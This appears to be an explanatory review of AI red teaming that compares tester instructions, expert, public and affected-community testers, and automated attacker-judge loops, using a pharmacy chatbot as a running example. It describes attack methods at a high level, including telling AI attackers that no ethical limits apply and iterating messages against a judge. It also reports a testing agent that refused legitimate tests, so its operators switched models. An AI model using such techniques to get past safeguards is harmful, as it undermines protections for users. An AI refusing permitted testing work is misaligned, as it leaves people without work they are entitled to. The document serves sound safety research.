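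Those habits also help explain why teams leave out context and particular users. Participants chose datasets because they were available, or because using the same data as earlier papers would allow a fair comparison. One participant said rewriting prompts contributed little technically, which reflects how the field rewards new methods more than knowledge of where people use a system. Since teams had not specified whom they wanted to protect when they made a dataset, they judged the results without a particular group in mind. No participant had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

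Most participants also left conversations out of their tests, with 19 of the 22 testing only single messages. A single message is easier to store, rerun and score, but it cannot reproduce the warfarin problem, which appears only over several messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English.

The participants knew that context matters, but they had no way to include this knowledge in their datasets and measures. One, a foreign researcher, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Another had asked, in English and in Chinese, whether long phone use affects eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic about going blind, while the Chinese answer dismissed the concern and encouraged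 the user to carry on.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

If a team writes its own instructions, it has many more choices to make than which harm to name. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier works, of which 38 used human testers and 190 described automated red teaming. Michael Feffer also led *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which had criticised the lack of structure in such exercises. The new review identifies thirteen dimensions along which instructions vary:

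| Dimension | Range in the works reviewed |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any harmful behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a short gloss, or categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A text model in a chat window, or an agent reached through a programming interface |
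| Activity guidelines | Forbidden actions, or orders to disregard ethical limits |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate roles for attacking, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score that guides the next attack |
| Reporting format | Free text or a fixed template |
| Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks for people; limits on the number of queries for programs |
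| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester separately |
| Incentives | Payment, prizes or an appeal to AI safety; reward signals for programs |

Human testers typically receive a goal and rules about what not to do, whereas AI testers often receive a role to play and a statement that no ethical limits apply to them. AI testers may get these instructions because their safety training would otherwise make them refuse the job.

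Two teams could test the same chatbot for the same harm using almost entirely different instructions. Readers often cannot tell when this happens, because some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions, and some researchers withhold them to prevent misuse.

### The same attacker with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences change the results. They took five real sets of instructions written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets in total.

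The same model then followed each set to write 100 attacks, which an automated procedure refined. The team tried them on five models with openly published weights, the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour. This made 22,500 attempts in total, and excluding failed responses left 20,812 valid results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and six or more counted as a success.

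The broadest instructions named only a kind of harm, the intermediate ones named a subtype, and the narrowest added a specific example. The attack success rates were:

| Kind of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

Intermediate instructions had the lowest overall rate, at 0.161. The subsequent rise to 0.173 came entirely from psychological harm, while the rate for the other two kinds of harm fell at each step. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow instruction helps an attacker concentrate, but works less well if it points to something the model is heavily guarded against or leaves too few ideas to try.

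However, the comparison is flawed because the more specific versions also changed the subject. "Autonomy harm" covers any loss of control over one's own decisions or work. The intermediate version was about copyright, and the narrow version added a request for a long passage from a particular novel. If models resist copyright violations better than other autonomy harms, success rates would fall even if specificity itself had no effect. A better test would describe the same harm at different levels of detail.

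Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (0.217) than when they did not (0.144). The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (0.151) than when they did not (0.187). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (0.149) than short ones (0.180) or long ones (0.192). Examples may help by giving the attacker something to imitate, and formal definitions may lower the rate by triggering refusals, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

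The evidence about examples and definitions is also much weaker than you would expect from 20,812 results. The researchers assigned the harm and the level of specificity, but only recorded whether each original instruction had examples or definitions. Only two of the five originals included examples, and two included definitions, so each comparison is between two documents and three. One of the three without examples came from a test of computer systems by security professionals. The version rewritten for copyright reasons told testers to scan for exposed code repositories, which is an unusual way to test a chatbot. Such peculiarities could explain much of the difference in results.

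The evidence had the same weakness in a replication, where a stronger model rewrote the instructions and produced the attacks. The effects had the same direction, but neither examples nor definitions had a statistically significant effect in the main test until the researchers removed an adjustment for differences between the five originals. Including examples is therefore only a promising idea to try.

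### Comparing the choice of harm with the choice of model

Feffer and colleagues measured how much instructions matter by comparing the effect of changing the kind of harm with that of changing the model under test. They used odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 17%, close to the average in the experiment, means odds of 17 to 83, or about 0.20.

Their statistical model estimates how far the three kinds of harm and the five models under test each spread around their average, after accounting for the other factors. It measures the spread on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the average, was 0.214 for kinds of harm and 0.273 for models. To convert these figures into multiples of the odds, one raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each power:

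- kind of harm: *e*^0.214 ≈ 1.24
- model under test: *e*^0.273 ≈ 1.31

A typical shift between kinds of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical shift between models. These shifts would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

This near-equality depends on the models the researchers chose. The five open models differed little in how easy they were to attack. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack, the standard deviation for models rose from 0.273 to 1.742. By the same conversion, the factor for the choice of model becomes about 5.7, far larger than the 1.24 originally estimated for the choice of harm.

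The instructions are also only part of the reason for the harm figure. A model may guard against physical harm better than against psychological harm, and a fair test should detect that. Still, the comparison shows that a single success rate for "safety" can change by several percentage points with the choice of harms, even if the system stays the same. All these figures come from one AI judge, and another might have produced quite different ones.

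### Is coverage a design decision?

Feffer and colleagues infer that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". In one sense this is clearly right, and hardly needs an experiment. If nobody tells the pharmacy's testers to look for dangerous drug combinations, a report that mentions none is no evidence that the chatbot handles them safely. The interviews with dataset makers also support this, since people who reused a list of harms rarely looked beyond it.

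The experiment cannot establish the stronger claim that instructions determine which harms a team will find, because it measured how often attacks succeeded and did not count how many different harms each set of instructions revealed. Suppose one instruction leads to twenty successes in a hundred attempts, all by the same trick, and another leads to ten successes in a hundred, each exposing a different fault. The second has better coverage despite having half the success rate. Feffer and colleagues give a few examples in which different instructions changed the content of the attacks, and they call these examples suggestive.

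The testers were also simulated. A program wrote attacks from its instructions and then refined them, and it could not drop the task for something that looked more important. A pharmacist who notices the chatbot confusing two brand names can switch to investigating that, if the instructions allow it and the reporting form has room for it. People may also misread an instruction, get bored with it or ignore it. The researchers present their simulations as a reason to run studies with human testers, not as a substitute for them.

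The designers decide where testers will look and how free they are to look elsewhere, but not what testers will find. This still supports the paper's recommendation that teams publish their instructions along with their success rates. If the exact wording could help attackers, a team can instead describe the instructions using the thirteen dimensions. A regulator who reads that a chatbot produced no dangerous combinations could then check whether anyone had asked for them.

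### Leaving testers free or directing them

The main argument for giving testers freedom is that an instruction can name only the harms its author has thought of. In an early exercise, Anthropic told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and encouraged them to make up their own topics. Studying conversations without preset categories can work in a similar way. One dataset maker interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied conversations in which users had tried to get round a chatbot's limits, and sorted them into six types of risk. Another had fixed 22 categories before testing began. Starting from the conversations can reveal a risk that nobody expected, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher interprets each one.

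However, testers without directions follow their own habits and, as the earlier public exercises showed, may keep returning to harms that are easy to produce. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that testers who look for as many failures as possible can overlook the cultural, social and political circumstances in which people use a system. They recommend narrowing the search with realistic scenarios that specify the type of interaction, a particular community's needs and where people will use the system. For instance, a scenario about teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend could reveal replies unsuitable for their age.

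In *STAR* (2024), a program fills in a template to produce the instructions for each attempt by a human tester. In the demonstration, it combined a rule from a private content safety policy, such as the rule on hate speech, with up to two demographic labels. One tester might have to attack on the basis of race, another on gender, and a third on a particular combination of the two. This spreads attempts over combinations that people might not choose themselves and makes it easier to repeat a test after a fix. But the program spreads testers evenly over the harms in the policy, and no instruction will cover a harm that the policy omits.

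Directing testers to specific combinations also takes more attempts as the number of combinations grows. If the pharmacy wants to cover four harms, five kinds of customer, two languages and three lengths of conversation, it has 120 combinations to test. If its testers have time for 600 attempts, each combination gets five. When a fault appears in 2% of replies within one combination, five attempts have only about a 10% chance of finding it. *STAR* also mentions a limit on how many details a tester can keep in mind at once.

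The choice between directed and free testing should depend on what the pharmacy wants to learn. It needs directed tests to find out whether the chatbot forgets a blood thinner, because testers who choose their own prompts may never mention one. Finding harms the pharmacy has overlooked requires free testing, ideally by people who know the problem from their own lives. With 600 attempts, the pharmacy could leave the first 150 free and add any new harms to its taxonomy. It could then make thirty directed attempts at each of the fifteen combinations that worry it most. Thirty independent attempts have about a 96% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one reply in ten.

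The chain should still invite testers, in the directed instructions, to report anything strange outside their task. It should also keep the success rates from free and directed attempts separate, because a combined rate would change with the mix of attempts even if the chatbot stayed the same.

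## Who does the testing: experts, the public and affected people

If the pharmacy chain gave the same instructions to a security specialist, a pharmacist, a paid crowdworker and a customer who takes warfarin, it could get four different lists of faults, because these testers know different things. The chain can also give them different roles by asking for their opinions, having them test the chatbot, or letting them help decide whether to launch it.

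### What different testers can find

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events. It describes three kinds of expertise that practitioners look for in testers. AI expertise is knowledge of how models work and where they tend to fail. Domain expertise comes from working in a field such as medicine or law. Cultural expertise comes from belonging to a social group and knowing what its members find offensive or harmful. A tester can have more than one kind of expertise.

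At the pharmacy, the main types of tester would probably differ as follows:

| Tester | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | A way from the chat window into other customers' records | A normal dose that is dangerous for this customer |
| Domain expert | Two medicines that should not be taken together | Questions worded as no professional would word them |
| Crowdworker | Common failures that appear in many short attempts | Failures that take a long conversation to appear |
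| Member of the public | Confusion over everyday words and local names | A wrong answer that sounds right |
| Affected person | An accurate reply that humiliates or ignores people in their position | Technical weaknesses, and harms to other groups |

Some practitioners think that companies undervalue specialist testers. One interviewee in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* complained that developers recruit people with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. The criticism is fair when the test is for leaked records, because an untrained tester's failure to break in is little evidence that the records are secure. It applies less when testers judge whether a reply insults someone. However, specialists who know a system well may become complacent and keep looking for the kinds of failure they already know.

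Domain experts matter most when a wrong answer looks right. For example, a customer who reads a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to report it. An interviewee trained in both medicine and machine learning had read many papers about models doing well on medical licensing questions, but she said those questions do not reflect the practice of medicine.

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts, but paying them by the task rewards speed. Researchers at Anthropic found that some of their crowdworkers wrote one template asking for an insult and then swapped in different words, without considering whether the attack was useful. This produces many attacks but few new ideas. The workers were responding sensibly to how the company paid them, so a developer that wants more thoughtful attacks should probably change the payment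 first.

Members of the public can ask about things that a developer doesn't know exist, as they did in two tests that required no technical skill. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only generalities. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir.

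Affected people may belong to any of these groups, and who counts as affected depends on the harm being tested. For example, the same customer can count as affected in a test of drug combinations but as an ordinary member of the public in a test of the refill service.

### Being consulted, testing and helping to decide

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to involve people who manage prescriptions for elderly relatives. It could consult ten of these carers by showing them its list of harms and asking what is missing. The carers might point out a serious problem, but the chain can ignore them without explaining why.

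The chain could instead have the carers test the chatbot. They would produce transcripts of failures, which are harder to dismiss than opinions. The chain would still decide which harms they test for, how much time they have and what to do about the results.

If the carers help to decide, they have a vote or a veto on a specific question, such as which harms to include or how many wrong doses are acceptable. They need time and enough information about the chatbot to judge its risks, and they take on some responsibility for the outcome. The chain has to accept that the decision may go against it.

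People may have more influence when they are consulted early than when they test a finished product. A carer who explains early on that she looks after two parents may persuade the chain to let one account hold several patients' records. If she discovers the problem only while testing the finished chatbot, the chain may just add a warning message.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* reports that one organiser of a public red teaming event said the public need not be involved in the details of AI design, because people just want protection. That is probably true of many customers, but the chain still needs to know what they want protection from, and customers may disagree with its staff about that.

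### Clinicians testing ChatGPT

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with domain experts. The 80 participants included clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Teams tested models with realistic clinical cases and classified inappropriate replies as problems of safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. Six medically trained reviewers then re-examined the prompts and replies.

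The exercise produced 376 different prompts. Chang and colleagues first tried them on three versions of ChatGPT and later on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event. This gave 1,504 replies, of which 20.1% were inappropriate:

| Version | Inappropriate replies |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% |

These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The percentages also didn't estimate how often patients received bad advice at the time, because the testers were looking for failures.

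A more lasting result is that 21.5% of the replies that were appropriate from GPT-3.5 became inappropriate in the newer versions, even though each newer version did better overall. A pharmacy that replaces the model behind its chatbot could therefore lose correct answers even if the chatbot improves on average. To find out, it would have to rerun its experts' prompts after each update and have someone with medical knowledge check the new replies.

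The exercise shows that a mixed team with clinicians can find many medical failures. There was no team without clinicians for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these failures such a team would have missed. The testers were independent of OpenAI, so they could publish their findings but had no say in how OpenAI responded.

### Public exercises from DEF CON to Singapore

The 2023 DEF CON competition is the best-known attempt to involve the public. In *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to organise the competition, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. The organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm to work from. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* found such lists helpful but noticed that testers rely on them even when encouraged to look further.

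The event also had an educational purpose, and participants disagreed about who gained from it. One student thought systems would become safer as more people tried them. Another saw benefits in open evaluation but worried that companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing to listen to communities. Both could be right, since students can learn how models fail from the same conversations that developers can use to train or test the next model.

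Kennedy and colleagues make a broader case for public exercises. They argue that a company's own team may lack diversity and prefer the company's categories of harm to those users would choose. Smaller firms that build applications on somebody else's model often do no advanced testing and trust that the model is safe enough, but a public body could supply both the testers and the test.

The second case took place on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The organisers selected testers from the 30 highest scorers in NIST's public ARIA contest. Four model owners submitted office software built on generative AI, with functions such as making videos from text and answering questions about documents. The testers worked in two teams and tried to produce failures in six risk categories.

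They also had to assess whether the categories, taken from NIST's AI 600-1, were useful for red teaming. This gave them a small role beyond testing, because they could criticise the official definitions of harm as well as the software. However, choosing people by their scores in a contest favours skilled attackers. Kennedy and colleagues report that the resulting team still had a wide range of backgrounds, but someone who was mainly good at asking ordinary questions would have had little chance of a place.

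WIRED reported in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Participants also found some of the risk categories too loosely defined to use. NIST did not publish its report on the exercise. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, NIST withheld this and several other AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Kennedy and colleagues refer only to an undisclosed US government partner, and call the results scientifically significant without reporting them.

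If this account is right, the exercise recruited testers from the public but did not publish its results, so other developers could not check their own software for the same faults, and outsiders could not tell whether the 139 findings were serious or mostly variations on a few tricks. Opening testing to the public doesn't make a system more accountable to them if they never learn what the testers found.

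The third case relied on testers' knowledge of their own languages and cultures. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on bias across nine countries and nine languages, partly in person and partly online. A stereotype that is obvious to people in one of these countries may mean nothing to a tester in another, and a translated English prompt may not draw it out of a model. Kennedy and colleagues write that partner institutes developed a method other countries can reuse, and that the data helped build new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Their account shows that such an exercise is feasible, but it doesn't give figures for each language, so readers can't tell how much the local testers added.

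### Testing a stereotype about oneself

A test for bias may need testers who have experienced that bias. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how this work affects the testers. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. A derogatory Korean term for these universities, *jibangdae*, implies that their graduates are less able, and graduates can face this prejudice when they apply for jobs or look for a partner. Outsiders may not recognise it as prejudice, because university entrance appears to reward only effort.

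The researchers advertised on two online community platforms and warned applicants that they might see offensive material. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, seven showed signs of trauma in a screening questionnaire. The researchers excluded them and gave them information about counselling. Each of the 20 people selected received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce stereotypes about graduates like themselves, while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. The participants then had a meditation break, an interview and a debriefing.

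#### What the testers found

Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. They used optional attack templates but filled them with situations they had lived through, heard about or feared, such as a job interview, a blind date or a meal with snobbish relatives. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he had the chatbot play such a parent.

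Participants' experience also helped them decide what to ask next. When a reply made them uneasy in a familiar way, they took it as a sign that they were close to something and pressed further. The attempts averaged 6.7 turns, and one lasted 26. By contrast, most of the dataset makers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had tested only single messages.

Much of what participants identified was subtle. They recorded 35 cases in which a chatbot treated regional universities or their graduates as inferior, and 27 in which it presented discrimination as a fact without criticising it. A chatbot offered to make the material more discriminatory in only 11 cases. Some replies advised graduates to overcome prejudice through their own efforts, which participants considered harmful because it accepted the prejudice as normal. A filter that looks for insults would probably miss such advice.

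One participant said that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask the deeper questions. The study makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because no outsiders attempted the same task. The templates may also account for some of the success.

#### What it did to them

Kim and colleagues measured participants' feelings before and after the task. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true average change were zero. The last two values of *d* and the *p*-value for negative emotions were calculated from the published test statistics.

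| Measure | Direction of change | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.09 | 0.708 |

The rises in distress and negative emotions are large, but the fall in esteem for the group is much less certain. With six measures, a common correction for multiple tests (dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six) would require a *p*-value below about 0.008. The first three results meet that threshold, but the fourth does not.

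Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable and suggest that participants may have protected themselves psychologically, but 20 people are too few to establish stability. Average self-esteem fell slightly, and the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from a small rise of about 0.2 to a fall of about 0.7, so the data are compatible with a fairly substantial loss.

The researchers recommended further support for five participants who had worrying reactions, including a pounding heartbeat, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. One participant stopped ten minutes early. Several took the chatbot's replies as a summary of what people secretly think, because the chatbot had learned from so much human writing, and one said it felt as though the whole world was speaking to her.

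The rules of the exercise added to the strain, since participants succeeded by getting a chatbot to insult them. One felt both hurt and proud after a successful attack. Another felt relieved when an attack failed, because the chatbot had defended people like her. A third felt ashamed of repeatedly presenting himself as inferior to make the chatbot agree. Kim and colleagues suggest counting good replies as successes too. This would give testers something positive to look for and show developers what the people affected consider a good answer.

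#### What they gained

Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and wanted to do it again, and 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short. They had rarely had a safe place to talk about this kind of discrimination. Several said they now trusted AI less because they had seen how easily a chatbot's responses came to reflect whatever view they gave it. Some wanted to warn others, for example by publishing articles about the process or having schools teach it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a move from passive user to guardian of their community.

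The evidence for greater agency is weaker than the evidence for distress. It comes from interviews just after the session, with volunteers who had been told that their work would help make AI safer. No questionnaire measured agency before and after. The finding still matters, because an organiser who looked only at the distress scores might exclude affected people to protect them, and many of these participants would have objected.

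Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no control group or later follow-up. They therefore can't separate the effect of attacking a stereotype about oneself from that of reading any offensive material, or say how long the distress or the sense of purpose lasted. The findings still give organisers good reason to plan for distress, even in a single short session with careful screening.

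### Invited after the system exists

The Korean participants tested commercial chatbots that were already in use. They could decide what to record as harmful but had no influence over what the chatbots were for or how companies built them. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* treats this as a general imbalance of power, in which public events let people evaluate finished systems but not shape those still in development.

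By the time the public tests a system, many decisions are expensive to reverse. One interviewee pointed out that training a large language model costs millions of dollars, so a developer might use red teaming results to adjust a model but would not retrain it from scratch. At the pharmacy, carers might discover that the chatbot confuses their medicines with those of the relative they look after, because each account can hold only one person's records. Three weeks before launch, the chain can tell carers not to use the chatbot, but it is unlikely to rebuild its accounts.

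There are still good reasons to test finished systems. People find it easier to criticise something they can use than to predict how an imaginary product will fail. One Korean participant had expected it to be impossible to get discriminatory language from a chatbot, and would presumably have said so if a developer had consulted them beforehand. A late test can also improve the next version. It teaches people about the limits of products they already use, which *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* itself counts as a benefit.

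Early access reveals unfinished products, so developers normally require testers to sign confidentiality agreements. But these agreements could lead outsiders who are brought in earlier to tell the developer less. Some contracted testers told the researchers that they had not raised a safety issue with a company they were working for, because doing so might have prevented them from speaking about it publicly later.

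These replies justify testing finished systems with the public, but not making it the only form of involvement. Before anyone designed the accounts, the pharmacy could have asked a few carers how they handle other people's prescriptions, without revealing secrets or giving them access to a model.

### Who can speak for whom

Even an early invitation reaches only some people. Open enrolment favours those with free time, a suitable computer and an interest in AI. The Korean researchers were right to exclude applicants with signs of trauma, but this meant that some of the people the stereotype may have hurt most did not contribute any attacks.

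A small team of testers picked at random can leave out small groups of users. If one customer in a hundred is blind and the pharmacy chain picks 20 testers at random, the chance that none of them is blind is 0.99^20, or about 82%. To find out how the chatbot works with a screen reader, the chain has to look for blind testers deliberately.

The chain then risks tokenism, which means including someone for appearance's sake. A single blind tester cannot show how blind customers differ from one another, and may find it hard to contradict a room full of engineers. The chain could still announce that it had involved disabled people. Kim and colleagues ask who benefits from inclusion, and warn that a company may use a community's insights to improve its product without protecting or recognising the people who supplied them.

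How much representativeness matters depends on the testers' task. If one blind customer cannot complete a refill, the fault is real whether or not she is typical. To find faults, the chain therefore needs a varied group of testers, but their proportions need not match the population's. Representation matters much more when the chain asks people to help decide which risks are acceptable, because they are accepting risks on behalf of others. Carers chosen by a patients' organisation would have a better claim to do that than carers who happened to answer an advertisement.

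The best protection against tokenism is to decide in advance what participants can change. The chain could promise, for example, to include in the taxonomy any harm that two or more carers name, and to explain in writing any decision to launch without fixing a problem they found. Who pays the testers matters too. An expert on AI policy interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* suggested that governments and foundations could pay them, which would give them less reason to please the developer.

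### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

A company can also fund outsiders without directing their work. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance on 27 July. Microsoft explained that no in-house team has all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find many of the most serious failures. Critics of in-house red teaming have made a similar argument for years.

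As part of the programme, Microsoft's AI red team is giving money to 18 university labs on six continents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. The gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft says it does not want to steer research towards particular products or results. Pistorius (2026) reported in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that a University of Washington lab that studies sociotechnical safety received $25,000. NYU (2026) announced the same amount for a group working on longer-term concerns about highly capable AI systems. If all 18 labs received this much, the total would be $450,000.

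Unrestricted money leaves researchers freer to criticise the company than a testing contract would, although a lab that hopes for another gift may still be cautious. A lab can also spend the money without testing any Microsoft product, and the gift doesn't give anyone a say in what the company releases. The programme mainly brings in more experts, and affected people will take part only if the labs involve them. Paying them need not cost much. The Korean researchers paid their 20 testers $760 in total, so one gift of $25,000 would pay the participants in about 32 studies of that size, before the cost of staff and psychological support.

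## Human testers and automated attacks compared

A pharmacist testing a pharmacy chain's chatbot might have forty careful conversations with it in a day, while a program could run thousands overnight. The program will probably record more failures, but most will be of the kinds someone programmed it to look for.

### How the automated loop works

Automated red teaming usually runs as a loop. A person gives an attacking model a goal, such as getting a chatbot to name a painkiller dose for a baby. The attacking model writes a message, the chatbot replies, and a judge, often a third model, scores how close the reply came to the goal. The attacking model revises its message using the reply and the score, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

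*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on training attacking models. In one of its experiments, an attacker that revised its message after each reply succeeded more often than one that sent the same number of independent messages. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its attacker targeted AI agents in customer-management software and succeeded about 37% of the time in the first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly 100% after ten.

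Repetition alone would explain part of that rise. If each of three independent attempts had a 37% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.63^3), or less often if some goals were harder than others. Revision therefore seems to have added at least ten percentage points by the third round.

The loop optimises the judge's score, so it misses any problem the judge doesn't score. Suppose the chatbot refuses to give the baby's dose but tells the mother that a responsible parent would have planned ahead. The judge records a failed attack, the attacking model tries different wording, and nobody reads the insult in the logs. A pharmacist would probably stop and report it. The chain could add a second judge for rudeness, but only after someone had thought to check for rudeness. It could also ask the judge to flag anything strange, but the results would depend on what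 the judge classifies as strange.

An attacking model may also raise its score with useless attacks. Wallace and colleagues had to reject attacks that changed parts of a system no real intruder could reach, and conversations no plausible user would have. They found that an attacker trained against a single target often settled on one narrow type of attack, and that training against several targets made its attacks more varied. People set these restrictions and write the goals, and the wording they choose can affect the success rate, as the experiment by Feffer and colleagues suggested.

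### Volume, cost and repeatability

Two papers from 2022 are early examples of human and automated testing. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to make a model behave badly. Perez and colleagues used one language model to write attacks on another. Wallace and colleagues cite this second paper as an early response to the cost of human testing. Automated attackers lacked variety for some time. OpenAI reported in 2024 that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

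The two approaches now differ broadly as follows:

| | Human testers | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Perhaps dozens of conversations a day each | Hundreds an hour or more |
| Cost | Wages for every attempt | Computing, setting up, and people's time to review results |
| Repeatability | Varies with skill, mood and memory | Can resend saved messages exactly |
| Novelty | New goals and new methods | New methods for a given goal |
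| Cultural knowledge | First-hand, but limited to the testers' own groups | Broad but second-hand, and probably weaker where little written material exists |
| Unforeseen harm | A tester may recognise it during the test | Easily missed if the judge's instructions don't cover it |

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains that the team turned to automation mainly because the growing number of products, and of things each product could do, had made fully manual testing impractical. The team uses PyRIT to produce variations on a prompt, run attacks over several turns and score the replies. Repeating a test also helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs.

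In one operation, the team checked an image generator for gender bias. Testers wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. Because a single image can't establish bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. If the generator made the boss a woman half the time, about 97% of 50-image sets would include between 18 and 32 female bosses, so a count of five would be strong evidence of bias. Software repeated the prompts, but a person had to come up with the scenarios.

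Newer tools automate more of the preparation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent from Dreadnode, a security company that sells such technology. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 types of attack, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one person used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and about 85% succeeded.

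That success rate is weak evidence about the strongest current models, because Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025. The three hours also covered only part of what the agent can do, and a full assessment takes days. The agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because the model running it classified the goal as harmful. To avoid such refusals, the researchers used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. An organisation that relied on a more cautious model could do the least testing on the most dangerous subjects.

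Running attacks quickly also shifts much of the work to reviewing the results. Help Net Security warns that people could easily mistake a dashboard listing 232 critical findings for security. If the pharmacy had that many findings, a pharmacist spending ten minutes on each would need nearly 39 hours to read them. Some would be the judge's mistakes, and others would describe the same fault in different words.

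Rerunning the same attacks is useful after a fix, but saved attacks become less informative as developers train against similar ones. Wallace and colleagues reran human attacks from a 2025 contest on GPT-5.6 and, after correcting one scoring error, found that none worked. When their automated attacker could write new attacks for the same model, they reported a success rate above zero but below 4%. A pharmacy that only reran its old attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that new ones would find.

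### Which approach succeeds more often?

Dreadnode compared manual and automated attacks, using records from Crucible, its public practice site. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 puzzles, such as extracting a secret from a protected model. Users who automated some or all of their work on a puzzle solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

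In 187 of the automated cases, the user had also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 fully automated ones. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless suggest that combining human creativity with automated searching may work best. This could still be true, because people may have started automating only after failing to solve a puzzle by hand, which would make the mixed cases harder than average.

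Because users chose their own methods, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation. People who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined than those who can't. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The researchers also used the number of requests to classify sessions, initially labelling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after three messages would normally have counted as a manual failure.

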